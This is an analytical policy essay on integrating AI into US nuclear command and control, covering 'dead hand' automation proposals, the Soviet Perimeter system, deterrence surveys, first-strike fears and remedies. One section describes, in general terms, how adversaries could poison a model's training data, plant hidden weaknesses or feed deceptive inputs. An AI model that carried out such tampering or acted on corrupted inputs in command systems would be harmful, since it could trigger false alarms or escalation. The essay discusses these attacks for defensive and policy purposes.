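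The best-known proposal is *America Needs a “Dead Hand”* (2019), by Adam Lowther, a deterrence specialist, and Curtis McGiffin, a retired colonel. Their argument starts from what they call attack-time compression. Missiles had already cut warning time from hours to minutes, and newer weapons could cut it further. They quote a RAND engineer's estimate that a hypersonic cruise missile might hit its target six minutes after launch. Stealthy cruise missiles could fly low, avoid radar and destroy parts of NC3 before the main attack. A first strike might also kill the country's leaders.

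Lowther and McGiffin expect AI that helps people detect attacks and pick options to relieve the time pressure only "to a small degree". This is awkward for supporters of partial integration who cite the warning window to show why speed matters, because Lowther and McGiffin use the same premise to argue for automation. In their proposal, the President would decide in advance how to respond to different attacks. AI would then detect an attack, choose the approved response that fitted it, and direct the forces.

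Lowther and McGiffin also considered three alternatives. The United States could build forces that would survive a surprise attack, for instance by putting land-based missiles on roads and railways. It could strike first when intelligence showed that an attack was imminent. Or it could place missiles close to its rivals, so that those rivals faced the same time pressure and had a reason to negotiate. Lowther and McGiffin saw drawbacks in every option and said their main concern was to make the United States confront the problem.

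*America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* (Lowther and McGiffin, 2024) describes the system in more detail. After an election, the new President would study a comprehensive set of attack scenarios and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would process warning data faster and show the President which of those responses best fitted the attack. In a crisis, the President could switch to automatic mode and tell the adversary it was on. The system would then detect incoming weapons, find the closest scenario and authorise the chosen response by itself.

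In this version, Lowther and McGiffin also answer critics who think of *The Terminator*, saying they want narrow algorithms for separate tasks and oppose using a general AI. To guard against errors, several algorithms of different design would have to agree before data moved forward, and a human would step in if they disagreed. Lowther and McGiffin accept that a President might currently refuse to choose responses in advance, but point out that nobody has tried it. They also think a President who had worked through the scenarios in peacetime would choose better than one who had never practised.

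The point about practice is persuasive, but it supports rehearsals, which don't need AI. The agreement rule is hard to reconcile with automatic mode, which is meant to guarantee a response when no human can give one. Suppose the first explosions damage the sensors, so that each of three algorithms has only an 80% chance of recognising the attack. If their errors are independent, all three will recognise it only about half the time, and otherwise the system would need a decision from a human, who might be dead.

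The matching step could also go wrong even when the algorithms work as designed. A single missile heading for Alaska might be the start of a war or an accidental launch. If the system's closest match is a limited attack, it would order the response for that scenario, whereas a President could call Moscow first.

Engineers would also find it very hard to show that automatic mode was safe enough to use. If the system ran for eight years without a false launch order, they could be 95% confident only that it would give one less than once in 1,000 days. The risk of a false launch during a 30-day crisis could still be nearly 3%. If an accidental nuclear war is as bad as a deliberate one, automatic mode would have to cut the chance of a deliberate attack by about three percentage points to offset that risk, which would be impossible if the chance was only 2% without it.

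### What the Soviet Union built

"Dead hand" was a nickname for the Soviet system Perimeter, which entered service in 1985 or 1986. *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine* (Thompson, 2009) describes how it worked, based partly on interviews with Valery Yarynich, a former colonel who helped build it. A senior official had to switch the system on in a crisis. It then used seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors to look for nuclear explosions on Soviet soil. If it detected any, it checked whether its links to the General Staff still worked. If they did, and there were no further signs of attack for perhaps 15 minutes to an hour, it shut down. If the links were down, it passed the authority to launch to whoever was on duty in a protected bunker. That person could fire command missiles that would fly across the country transmitting launch orders to the surviving nuclear missiles.

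Witnesses disagree about how much those people mattered. Blair wrote in *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (1993) that a small team carried out "certain mechanical procedures" and the rest was fully automated. Yarynich stressed to Thompson that the people in the bunker "can" launch, which implies they could also refuse. But when Thompson asked what he would do in their place, Yarynich said he didn't know. ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) reports a similar dispute over whether the officers would have deliberated or followed their training.

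Soviet designers also worked on a trigger that needed no human. The missile engineer Viktor Surikov told an American interviewer in 1993 that he and his staff had designed one and senior officials had approved it. He said Marshal Akhromeev then rejected the design and it "was never realized" (Hines, Mishulovich and Shull, *Soviet Intentions 1965-1985*, 1995). A Soviet general said the military had stopped developing such systems because they were too dangerous and unreliable. But Burr and Savranskaya note that several other interviewees believed the military had deployed an automatic trigger for use in crises. Surikov's account seems the most credible, since an engineer has little reason to invent the rejection of his own design.

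A more important difference from the American proposal is that Perimeter waited for nuclear explosions and a loss of contact with the leadership, while Lowther and McGiffin's automatic mode would respond to weapons still in flight. Explosions on a country's own soil are much easier to confirm than distant launches. According to Yarynich and another former Soviet official, the system was meant to let leaders who received an ambiguous warning switch it on and wait, knowing that retaliation would follow a real attack but not a false alarm, such as a flock of geese on radar.

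The Soviet Union kept Perimeter secret, so it could hardly have deterred the United States. It was meant to restrain Soviet leaders who might otherwise have fired too soon. Blair told ABC News that by relieving the pressure to fire early, Perimeter made a launch on false warning less likely. It also carried risks, and RAND lists a false indication of attack from the system among three main scenarios for an inadvertent nuclear war. But Perimeter's best feature was that it let leaders wait, and an American system that fired at the first confirmed warning would not.

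The United States dealt with the danger to its leaders mainly by relying on people. Thompson reports that it kept aircraft in the air with crews authorized to order retaliation, and told the Soviet Union about them. Blair adds that American commanders had advance authority to retaliate if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. Delegation has its own danger, because an officer might misuse the authority, but it shows that the country can still retaliate after the President's death without a machine to give the order.

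Perimeter probably still exists. The commander of Russia's missile forces said in 2011 that it was on combat duty (Ryabikhin 2019, *Russia's NC3 and Early Warning Systems*). Its current capabilities are unknown, and reports that it now uses AI are unconfirmed.

### Are automated threats more believable?

Lowther and McGiffin assume that an automatic response would make an adversary more cautious. In *Delegating Destruction*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) tested a related idea with British members of parliament (MPs) and members of the public. They reasoned that a nuclear threat against another nuclear power is hard to believe because carrying it out would be suicidal. A computer would not take that into account unless somebody programmed it to.

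In the scenario, Russia invades Estonia in 2030. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and other European countries if NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version, humans keep control of the launch. In the other, Putin announces that an AI system will launch automatically if Russia's early-warning system detects NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence has confirmed the order in both versions, and in the automated version the system is switched on.

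Respondents estimated the chance that Russia would use a nuclear weapon if NATO attacked its forces. They also said whether they would support Britain joining such an attack.

| Sample | Threats each person saw | Effect of automation on expected nuclear use | Effect of automation on support for attacking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 800 members of the public, September 2023 | One | About 12 percentage points higher | Lower, with 20% strongly opposed instead of 11% |
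| About 1,060 members of the public, February 2024 | One | Higher | No statistically significant difference |
| 117 MPs, October 2024 | Both | None (about 39% either way) | About 9 percentage points lower |

The first survey included a sentence saying that a computer, not Putin, would make the final decision. The later surveys left that sentence out because a real system might have an override. The omission may be why the second survey found no clear effect on willingness to back down.

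The MPs' answers are the most relevant to policy and the hardest to explain. Automation made them less willing to attack, but it didn't make them think nuclear use was more likely. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the MPs were less sure of their estimates when a machine was in charge, or thought voters would more easily forgive them for backing down. The experiment didn't test either explanation, and a nine-point difference among 117 MPs amounts to ten or eleven people. In a later War on the Rocks article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot* (2026), Schwartz and Horowitz say that automated threats were more credible and made respondents more willing to back down. The MPs' answers support the claim about backing down but not the one about credibility.

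Together, the surveys are moderate evidence that automating a launch can make a threat more effective. Real governments might react less strongly than survey respondents, because they would have to work out whether the system existed, whether it was on, and whether Putin had kept a secret way to stop it.

The experiment did not test decision support. Neither version mentioned AI that analyses intelligence or drafts options. The effect came from taking the launch decision away from a human, which supporters of partial integration promise not to do, so they can't use this result as evidence that their proposal would deter anyone.

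The result also concerns a threat that people have good reason to doubt. Automation would therefore add most to deterring a limited strike, where the President's response is uncertain. In theory, an automatic nuclear response to such a strike would be an excellent deterrent.

But a limited strike is also when the President would have the most reason to want a choice. Some of the American victories in Keay and Peters's simulations followed restraint that an automatic response would have ruled out.

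### Reasons to keep the decision human

Supporters of partial integration tend to promise that a human will make the launch decision but say little about why that matters. The most familiar reason is that nobody can undo a mistaken launch. Depp and Scharre argued in War on the Rocks that AI often lacks the grasp of context that Petrov showed in 1983. According to AI Frontiers, an AI trusted with nuclear decisions would also have to resist adversaries who manipulated its input data, which has proved very difficult.

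These are good reasons for now, but they depend on how well AI performs. If a future system recognised attacks more reliably than any President and resisted every known form of tampering, the risk of error would become an argument for automation. Running such a system alongside the existing one could never prove it safe enough, but a government impressed by its record might adopt it without that proof.

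Cotton also promised to preserve accountability, which is a reason to avoid automated launch that depends less on how well the system performs. Lowther and McGiffin say that their design avoids giving AI decision-making authority, and they could reply that the President would have chosen every response personally. But an algorithm would still judge that an attack was under way and which scenario it most resembled, and the President could not answer for those judgements. Accountability matters before a launch as well as after it, because people who expect to answer for a decision have a reason to check the facts.

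The United States can also wait before launching, because its submarines at sea would probably survive an attack. A six-minute warning matters mainly for weapons and leaders that the attack could destroy. Neither of Lowther and McGiffin's articles discusses the American submarines already at sea, although their first alternative, a stronger second strike, also depends on forces surviving an attack. The submarines would still need an order, so the strength of this reason depends on the arrangements for replacing a dead President and reaching the crews.

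The limit on automated launch could also weaken without anyone trusting AI more. LawAI suggests that if very advanced AI threatened leaders or nuclear arsenals, governments might give more people the authority to launch, or build "dead hand" systems. Schwartz and Horowitz think that automation might appeal to leaders of countries without a secure second strike. A country with a few vulnerable missiles may therefore not be persuaded by a limit justified by the ability of American submarines to survive a first strike.

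The remaining reason is that the President should be able to decide not to retaliate. Once an attack has happened, deterrence has failed, and retaliation can't bring back the dead. The President might learn that the launch was an accident or came from a different country than first thought, or might see a chance to end the war before more cities are destroyed. An automated response would have been chosen months earlier, without any of this information.

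A more capable AI wouldn't remove this difficulty. Automation makes a threat more credible largely because nobody can change their mind later. If engineers built a system designed to hold fire whenever a good President would, an adversary could hope for that restraint just as it might hope for the President's, and most of the extra credibility would disappear. A government has to choose between that credibility and the ability to reconsider, however accurate its software becomes.

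Preserving the ability to refrain from launching seems to be a principled reason to stop short of automating the launch decision, though not an absolute one. A government that feared a surprise attack enough might give up that ability. But it would have to do so knowingly, and better test results alone would not justify the choice.

### Could the limit still move?

A government might keep the principle of human control over launch and still make it easy to abandon. In Lowther and McGiffin's design, manual mode is a form of decision support, because the system shows the President an option and waits for a decision. Automatic mode uses the same sensors, scenarios and matching software, so a military that built manual mode would already have most of automatic mode. A frightened President could then automate launch by changing a setting.

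Russia's early-warning system shows how confidence in software can reduce the human role. Ryabikhin writes that its designers planned for an operator to assess satellite images alongside the automatic channel, but later dropped the operator's channel. They argued that highly qualified professionals had written and tested the algorithm, while an operator had less training and might be affected by emotion. The system now raises the threat level automatically, and the operator can only argue that the warning is false. Russia's leaders still decide whether to launch, but the warning that reaches them does not need human approval.

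The United States could make a similar shift to automatic mode harder by keeping the software that suggests a response electronically separate from the equipment that transmits launch orders. A President who wanted automatic mode would then have to order new hardware, and installing it would take longer than a crisis would last and give other officials time to object.

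## Could partial integration weaken deterrence?

Partial integration could weaken deterrence even if a human always made the launch decision and the software worked as intended. Deterrence depends on what an adversary believes, and a tool that helps the President understand a crisis might convince a rival that the United States was preparing to disarm it. AI also gives attackers a new target, and it can influence leaders through systems that nobody thinks of as part of NC3.

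### The same tool, seen from the other side

If the United States used AI to track a rival's mobile missile launchers, STRATCOM would get earlier warning because analysts would notice launchers leaving their bases. But the rival moves its launchers so that no attacker can destroy them all at once. An attacker would need to know where they were, and the rival can't tell whether the United States is tracking them for warning or to prepare an attack.

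Faster analysis could make the area an attacker has to hit much smaller. Suppose a launcher drives at 40 kilometres an hour, and an American missile takes 30 minutes to arrive. If analysts need an hour to find the launcher in a satellite image, it could be 60 kilometres away when the missile lands, anywhere in an area of about 11,300 square kilometres. If software finds it instantly, the area shrinks to about 1,260 square kilometres. A warhead that wrecked every launcher within five kilometres would cover about 80 square kilometres, so the attacker would need about 16 warheads per launcher instead of more than 140. These figures are illustrative, and 16 is still far too many for a practical attack. But the reduction comes entirely from processing images faster, which is what Cotton wanted for an overloaded staff.

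Michael Horowitz, a political scientist and former Pentagon official, writes in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability* that drones could watch launchers continuously, and AI could combine their images with other intelligence almost in real time. Sensors in narrow waters, such as those between Greenland, Iceland and the United Kingdom, could detect missile submarines passing through. But he cautions that an attacker would have to follow all the launchers at once, send their positions to its weapons and strike before they moved, while the other side was trying to hide them. Underwater drones have little power and can't easily communicate, so they would struggle to follow a submarine. Even watching the narrow waters would take so many sensors that batteries and electronics, as well as AI, would have to improve.

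These are good reasons to doubt that a disarming attack would work, but they might not reassure a rival that fears one. Suppose the rival has 100 launchers and American systems can track 70% of them at any time. If a strike destroyed 80% of the tracked launchers, 44 of the 100 would survive, and American officials would see no prospect of disarming the rival. The rival doesn't know these figures and might cautiously assume 98% for both. It would then expect to keep only about four launchers, and American missile defences might stop the missiles they fired. The United States could correct this mistake only by revealing how well its tracking works, which would help the rival hide its launchers.

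It isn't clear which country would lose most if such tracking became possible. Ford (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weaponry*, notes that American submarines hide in the deep ocean, while Russia and China keep theirs in "bastions", defended waters near home, and depend much more on mobile land-based missiles. AI that made the oceans transparent would threaten the American deterrent, but the bastions are smaller, so searchers might find the submarines there sooner. *Averting AI Armageddon* (2025), from the Washington think tank CNAS, describes a shift from the Cold War's nuclear order, led by two powers, to a more volatile one with three. With three powers, a system bought to watch China could also alarm Russia.

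Some AI planning tools could alarm a rival even if they didn't help locate its weapons. Austin Long, a nuclear specialist at MIT, describes one in an essay for the Federation of American Scientists' *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Risks* (2026). If a missile failed at launch, AI could immediately work out whether another could cover the same target. Long notes that this might let a country deploy fewer weapons. For example, if one missile in ten fails, a planner who wants a 99% chance of covering each of 100 targets needs two missiles for each, or 200 in total. With instant replacement, about 111 would be enough. The country could retire the other 89 or aim them at more targets, and a cautious rival would plan for the second possibility.

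### How a frightened rival might respond

A rival that feared losing its second-strike capability could disperse its launchers early in a crisis. This would make them harder to hit, but it might look like preparation for an attack. The rival could also build more missiles. In an interview for the Texas National Security Review's *Challenges and Opportunities for AI in Military Systems*, Horowitz says that China seems to be expanding its nuclear arsenal partly because it wants a more dependable retaliatory force.

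The most dangerous response would be to plan to launch sooner, or to let local commanders launch without further orders, because a false alarm would then be more likely to start a war. Fear of an American first strike could also weaken deterrence. In the earlier deterrence model, a full-scale attack would gain 10 and retaliation would cost 1,000. Suppose American tracking convinces a Russian leader that there is a 20% chance of an American first strike. That strike would also cost Russia 1,000, but attacking now would prevent it. Waiting then has an expected cost of 200, and the chance of retaliation needed to deter an attack rises from about 1% to about 21%. Deterrence would still hold if the leader thought retaliation 95% likely, but the fear would have reduced the safety margin by about 20 percentage points, while the improvement to NC3 in the earlier example added only four.

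In the interview, Horowitz worries much less about the United States than about countries such as North Korea, because he expects countries that trust their second strike to take fewer risks with nuclear AI. But he also raises the possibility that only the United States has a second-strike force it can fully rely on, since Russia and China have worried for decades about an American attack on their leadership. If so, his theory weakens the case for better tracking, because the United States needs the extra confidence least, and better tracking could make its rivals more willing to automate by reducing their confidence in their own second strike.

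Supporters could reply that these rivals already fear an American first strike, so better tracking would change little. They could also argue that some fear is useful. Cotton said that uncertainty in an adversary's calculations enhances deterrence, and there is a Cold War precedent. Ford describes a unit that the Joint Chiefs of Staff created in 1982–83 to explore jamming Soviet command networks and inserting signals into them, as part of a strategy against Soviet missile submarines. The Navy openly prepared to hunt those submarines in their home waters. American officials believed that threatening the forces the Soviet Union would need in a war helped deter it from starting one.

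That argument has some force in peacetime, when a government has years to weigh the risks of war, but much less in a crisis, when the same government may think it has hours to use its missiles or lose them. The Soviet missile officer interviewed in 1992 had responded to the threat of a first strike by trying to speed up launch. The objection mainly concerns AI that tracks an adversary's nuclear forces or makes attacks on them more efficient, and hardly applies to AI that predicts when an American generator will fail.

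### New ways to attack the system

AI also gives an adversary more ways to interfere with NC3. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons Command* describes several in general terms. An attacker could corrupt a model's training data or tamper with its code to plant a hidden weakness before it enters service. Once the model is in use, they could feed it inputs designed to make it misread a situation or leak secrets. Large models are so opaque that their operators might not notice such attacks.

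An attacker might not have to attack the military's own networks directly, because contractors supply much of the software. *AI-NC3 Integration in an Adversarial Context* (Wehsener, Reddie and colleagues, 2023) cites the Stuxnet attack on Iran's uranium centrifuges, which succeeded although the equipment had no direct connection to outside networks. It also cites the 2020 SolarWinds hack as a warning about insecure suppliers, and recommends that NC3 planners assume an intruder has already got in.

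An attack on a model's training data could weaken deterrence even if it corrupted no warnings. If officers learned in a crisis that someone might have altered the data two years earlier, they might not know which of the model's outputs to believe. Wehsener and colleagues warn that poisoned data could paralyse decision-making or lead to unintended escalation. An adversary that expected paralysis might think a limited attack was safer.

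In reply, supporters make a strong case that AI can also defend the system. Rivals will use AI to attack NC3 whether or not NC3 itself uses AI, so refusing it would not keep the network safe. Scharre and Depp noted that some defensive use of AI is already under way, and the Federation of American Scientists lists finding software flaws among the lower-risk uses that the government should try first.

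The risk of partial integration depends on whether the AI stays in the system. Engineers could use a model to search NC3 software for flaws before the software enters service, fix what the model finds, test the repairs and then remove the model. Attackers would have fewer flaws to exploit and no new target. This seems one of the safest ways to use AI in NC3, provided the model doesn't leak what it found.

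A model that watches the live network is more complicated because it can be wrong about an attack. Ford describes both kinds of error. If the model misses a real intrusion, the country could lose control of its forces. If it reports one that isn't happening, leaders might think an enemy was cutting off their command system and feel pressure to use their weapons while they still could. A model that averaged one serious false alarm a year would have about an 8% chance of raising one during a 30-day crisis. The military could reduce the danger if its standard response to an alarm were to switch to backup links and check manually, without raising the alert level of nuclear forces.

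Each use of AI needs to be worth the risk it adds, so the benefits of cyber defence don't justify other uses. A tool that ranks strike options is still a target, even if another tool protects the network around it well.

### False confidence from outside nuclear command

Jack Shanahan, a retired Air Force lieutenant general who led Project Maven in its early years, thinks the debate covers too few of the places where AI could be dangerous. In a September 2025 article for the Arms Control Association, he argues that AI could give leaders "false confidence" in the information behind a nuclear decision. Much of that information comes from intelligence systems, conventional sensors and ordinary office networks. The Air Force alone owns more than 100 NC3 systems, and far more systems outside NC3 feed or could feed into them.

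Suppose that in a crisis a regional headquarters, an intelligence agency and an ally each tell the President's advisers that a rival is preparing its missiles. If each source is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the chance that all three are wrong is one in 1,000. But if all three staffs used the same language model to summarise the same intercepted messages, the chance could be close to one in ten. This could happen without anyone lying or breaking a rule, even if a human signed each report.

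Shanahan's remedy is for national security leaders to require staff to disclose any use of generative AI in assessments that support nuclear options. He admits that this will be difficult, because a model's output may shape a general assessment that later feeds into nuclear planning without anyone mentioning the model. He also worries about AI agents, which can act across networks by themselves, and about errors that spread from one model to another. He wants all these connections studied in detail before a crisis, since leaders might have no time to ask about them during one.

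Other evidence suggests that officials may trust AI too little. When Wehsener and colleagues ran a tabletop exercise, players had more confidence in human sources than in AI decision support. Horowitz expects trust in a technology to start too high, then fall too low, and eventually match the technology's performance. He thinks the early overconfidence is the most dangerous stage for stability, and that slightly too much distrust might even be useful in detecting missile attacks. But distrust protects leaders only if they know that AI was involved, as players in an exercise do when a source is labelled as AI. A President can't discount a model's output if three staffs relied on it without saying so.

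Shanahan judges that the risks to stability probably outweigh the benefits if AI greatly speeds up nuclear decisions or reduces human involvement in launching weapons. But he expects AI to be highly valuable in warhead design and weapon safety, and accepts that it could improve early warning. His judgement therefore counts against the argument for speed much more than against partial integration as a whole. He also says there is no evidence that any nuclear state intends to put AI directly into NC3. That is hard to reconcile with the testimony he quotes from Cotton, unless he is excluding the supporting tools that Cotton had in mind.

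Ford goes further, arguing that AI in conventional war is potentially a much greater nuclear risk than AI in nuclear command. An AI tool that plans conventional strikes might recommend destroying a headquarters to disrupt the enemy's army. If the same headquarters also controlled nuclear forces, the enemy might conclude that a nuclear attack had begun. Commanders approving targets quickly could miss the headquarters' nuclear role. Kimball (2026) says in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure linked to nuclear weapons in its 2025 war with Pakistan. Pakistan did not respond with nuclear weapons, but the case shows that such targets are not off limits in practice.

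Supporters can fairly say that this is not an argument for keeping AI out of NC3, because conventional forces will use it anyway. Ford himself favours AI decision support for the President. He thinks the existing choice of prepared strikes is probably narrow, and that a good tool could help a President spare particular targets or compare civilian casualties in the few minutes available. He may be right that this would be better than the present system. But the tool would draw on the same intelligence as other systems, so it would need to show where its information came from and whether another model had already processed it.

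### Would rivals copy the tools but not the safeguards?

The United States could test its own tools carefully and still be in danger from a rival that didn't. If a Russian model misclassified an exercise as an attack, the quality of American software would not help much. American adoption might make such an error more likely by leading rivals to believe they were falling behind.

The United States, Britain, France and China have all made some commitment to human control over nuclear use. Russia has said the least about its intentions, and Horowitz calls it the "wild card". The little information available suggests that Russian officials are also sceptical of letting machines decide. But the Soviet Union built Perimeter, and Russia is developing Poseidon, an uncrewed underwater vehicle that would carry a nuclear weapon, and has removed an operator's check from its early-warning system. Russia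 therefore didn't need an American example to become more comfortable with automation.

China's commitment covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons. Mennesson and Harjani (2025), in *AI, NC3 and the Future of Strategic Stability in the Trump 2.0 Era*, found that China's July 2025 plan for AI governance did not mention military uses. Chinese experts are debating how AI could help with situational awareness and missile targeting. The Trump administration's AI Action Plan doesn't discuss nuclear command either, so China has little information with which to judge American intentions. Participants in a 2025 Federation of American Scientists workshop worried that states without such information would assume the worst, for example that a rival had connected automatic launch to its warning sensors.

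Analysts disagree about whether authoritarian governments are more likely to misuse nuclear AI. According to AI Frontiers, their leaders are even less inclined than others to hand over important decisions, and in China only Xi, as chairman of the Central Military Commission, can order a launch. Horowitz agrees that leaders like control but adds that autocrats distrust their own officers and may welcome machines that let them rely on fewer people. Both could be right, since an autocrat might keep the launch decision but use machines to replace the officers who assess warnings and carry out orders. That arrangement would satisfy a pledge of human control while still removing people like Petrov.

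There is little evidence so far that rivals are copying American nuclear AI, with or without safeguards. Supporters can also argue that Russia and China will pursue these tools whatever the United States does, and Horowitz warns that adopting useful AI too slowly is also a risk. American restraint alone probably wouldn't stop either country. But the United States could make its own adoption less alarming by publishing what it will not automate and how it tests the AI it does use.

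### What the remedies would change

The Federation of American Scientists wants Pentagon offices, STRATCOM, DARPA and the agency that maintains nuclear warheads to write a common guide for assessing AI, which the Pentagon's chief AI office and STRATCOM would then apply. Testers would measure how often a model invented information when given data similar to what it would process in service. They would also watch operators use it while tired, distracted or under pressure, and simulate attacks on the software and its users. The Federation also wants DARPA and the AI office to join the Nuclear Weapons Council, which approves military requirements for the arsenal.

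This would fill a gap, because the 2025 workshop found no agreed American guidance for judging such tools or for comparing them with other ways to gain time, such as a change in doctrine. The federation's 2026 report adds that a tool approved for a support task should not be used for a more sensitive one without new tests and permission. Testing and approval would delay the tools' introduction, but the tools would run as fast as before once approved. If testing took a year and the supplier released an update every three months, the military would always be about four versions behind. That matters little for recognising missile plumes, but more for cyber defence, where attackers keep improving.

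Testing would do nothing to calm a rival. A launcher-tracking system that passed every test would be more frightening than one that failed.

Confidence-building measures address that problem more directly. These steps reduce the risk of a war neither side wants, usually without a formal treaty. Wehsener and colleagues suggest promises to limit AI in certain systems, shared standards, training for officials and better crisis communications. Horowitz proposes an agreement on incidents involving autonomous systems, modelled on the US–Soviet Incidents at Sea Agreement. If a software fault sent an American drone towards a Russian submarine base, officers would have an established way to explain the fault, and perhaps a better chance of being believed.

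Such measures would slow decisions very little, because a hotline call could use some of the hours that AI saved in planning. But promises about software are very hard to verify, because no government will let a rival inspect its nuclear computers. Countries may also worry that sharing safety methods would reveal their capabilities or improve a rival's. The states least confident in their second strike have the strongest reasons to refuse, even though their promises would matter most.

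Kimball, who heads the Arms Control Association, proposes more demanding changes. Nuclear-armed states would formally commit to human control and hold technical talks on automated "firebreaks" that stop AI from taking steps towards nuclear escalation. Their militaries would regularly report how they use AI in nuclear operations, and independent auditors would check their practices. The states would also move away from plans for prompt retaliation and agree that the sole purpose of nuclear weapons is to deter nuclear attack.

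| Remedy | Rivals' fear of a first strike | Attacks on AI tools | Hidden influence from outside NC3 | Cost to speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Testing framework | No help | Most help | Helps only if it covers those tools | Slower introduction |
| Crisis channels and incident agreements | Some help | Little help | Little help | Very small |
| Reports and independent audits | Some help, if rivals believe them | Helps find weaknesses | Could reveal unreported uses | Staff time and some secrecy |
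| Ending plans for prompt retaliation | Some help | No direct help | More time to notice errors | Gives up launch under attack |

None of these would fully remove the fear of a first strike, since a rival can't be sure the United States would keep its word. A limit on tracking, such as a promise not to follow missile submarines continuously in their home waters, would help more. But it would be hard to check, and the United States would lose intelligence that might give early warning.

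A sole-purpose pledge would have a drawback unrelated to AI. The United States has long kept open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to a devastating conventional attack, partly to protect its allies. Giving up that option might reassure Russia and China but worry Japan or Poland.

Ending plans for prompt retaliation would most weaken the case for speed, because the President would have much less use for the few minutes that AI might save during an attack.
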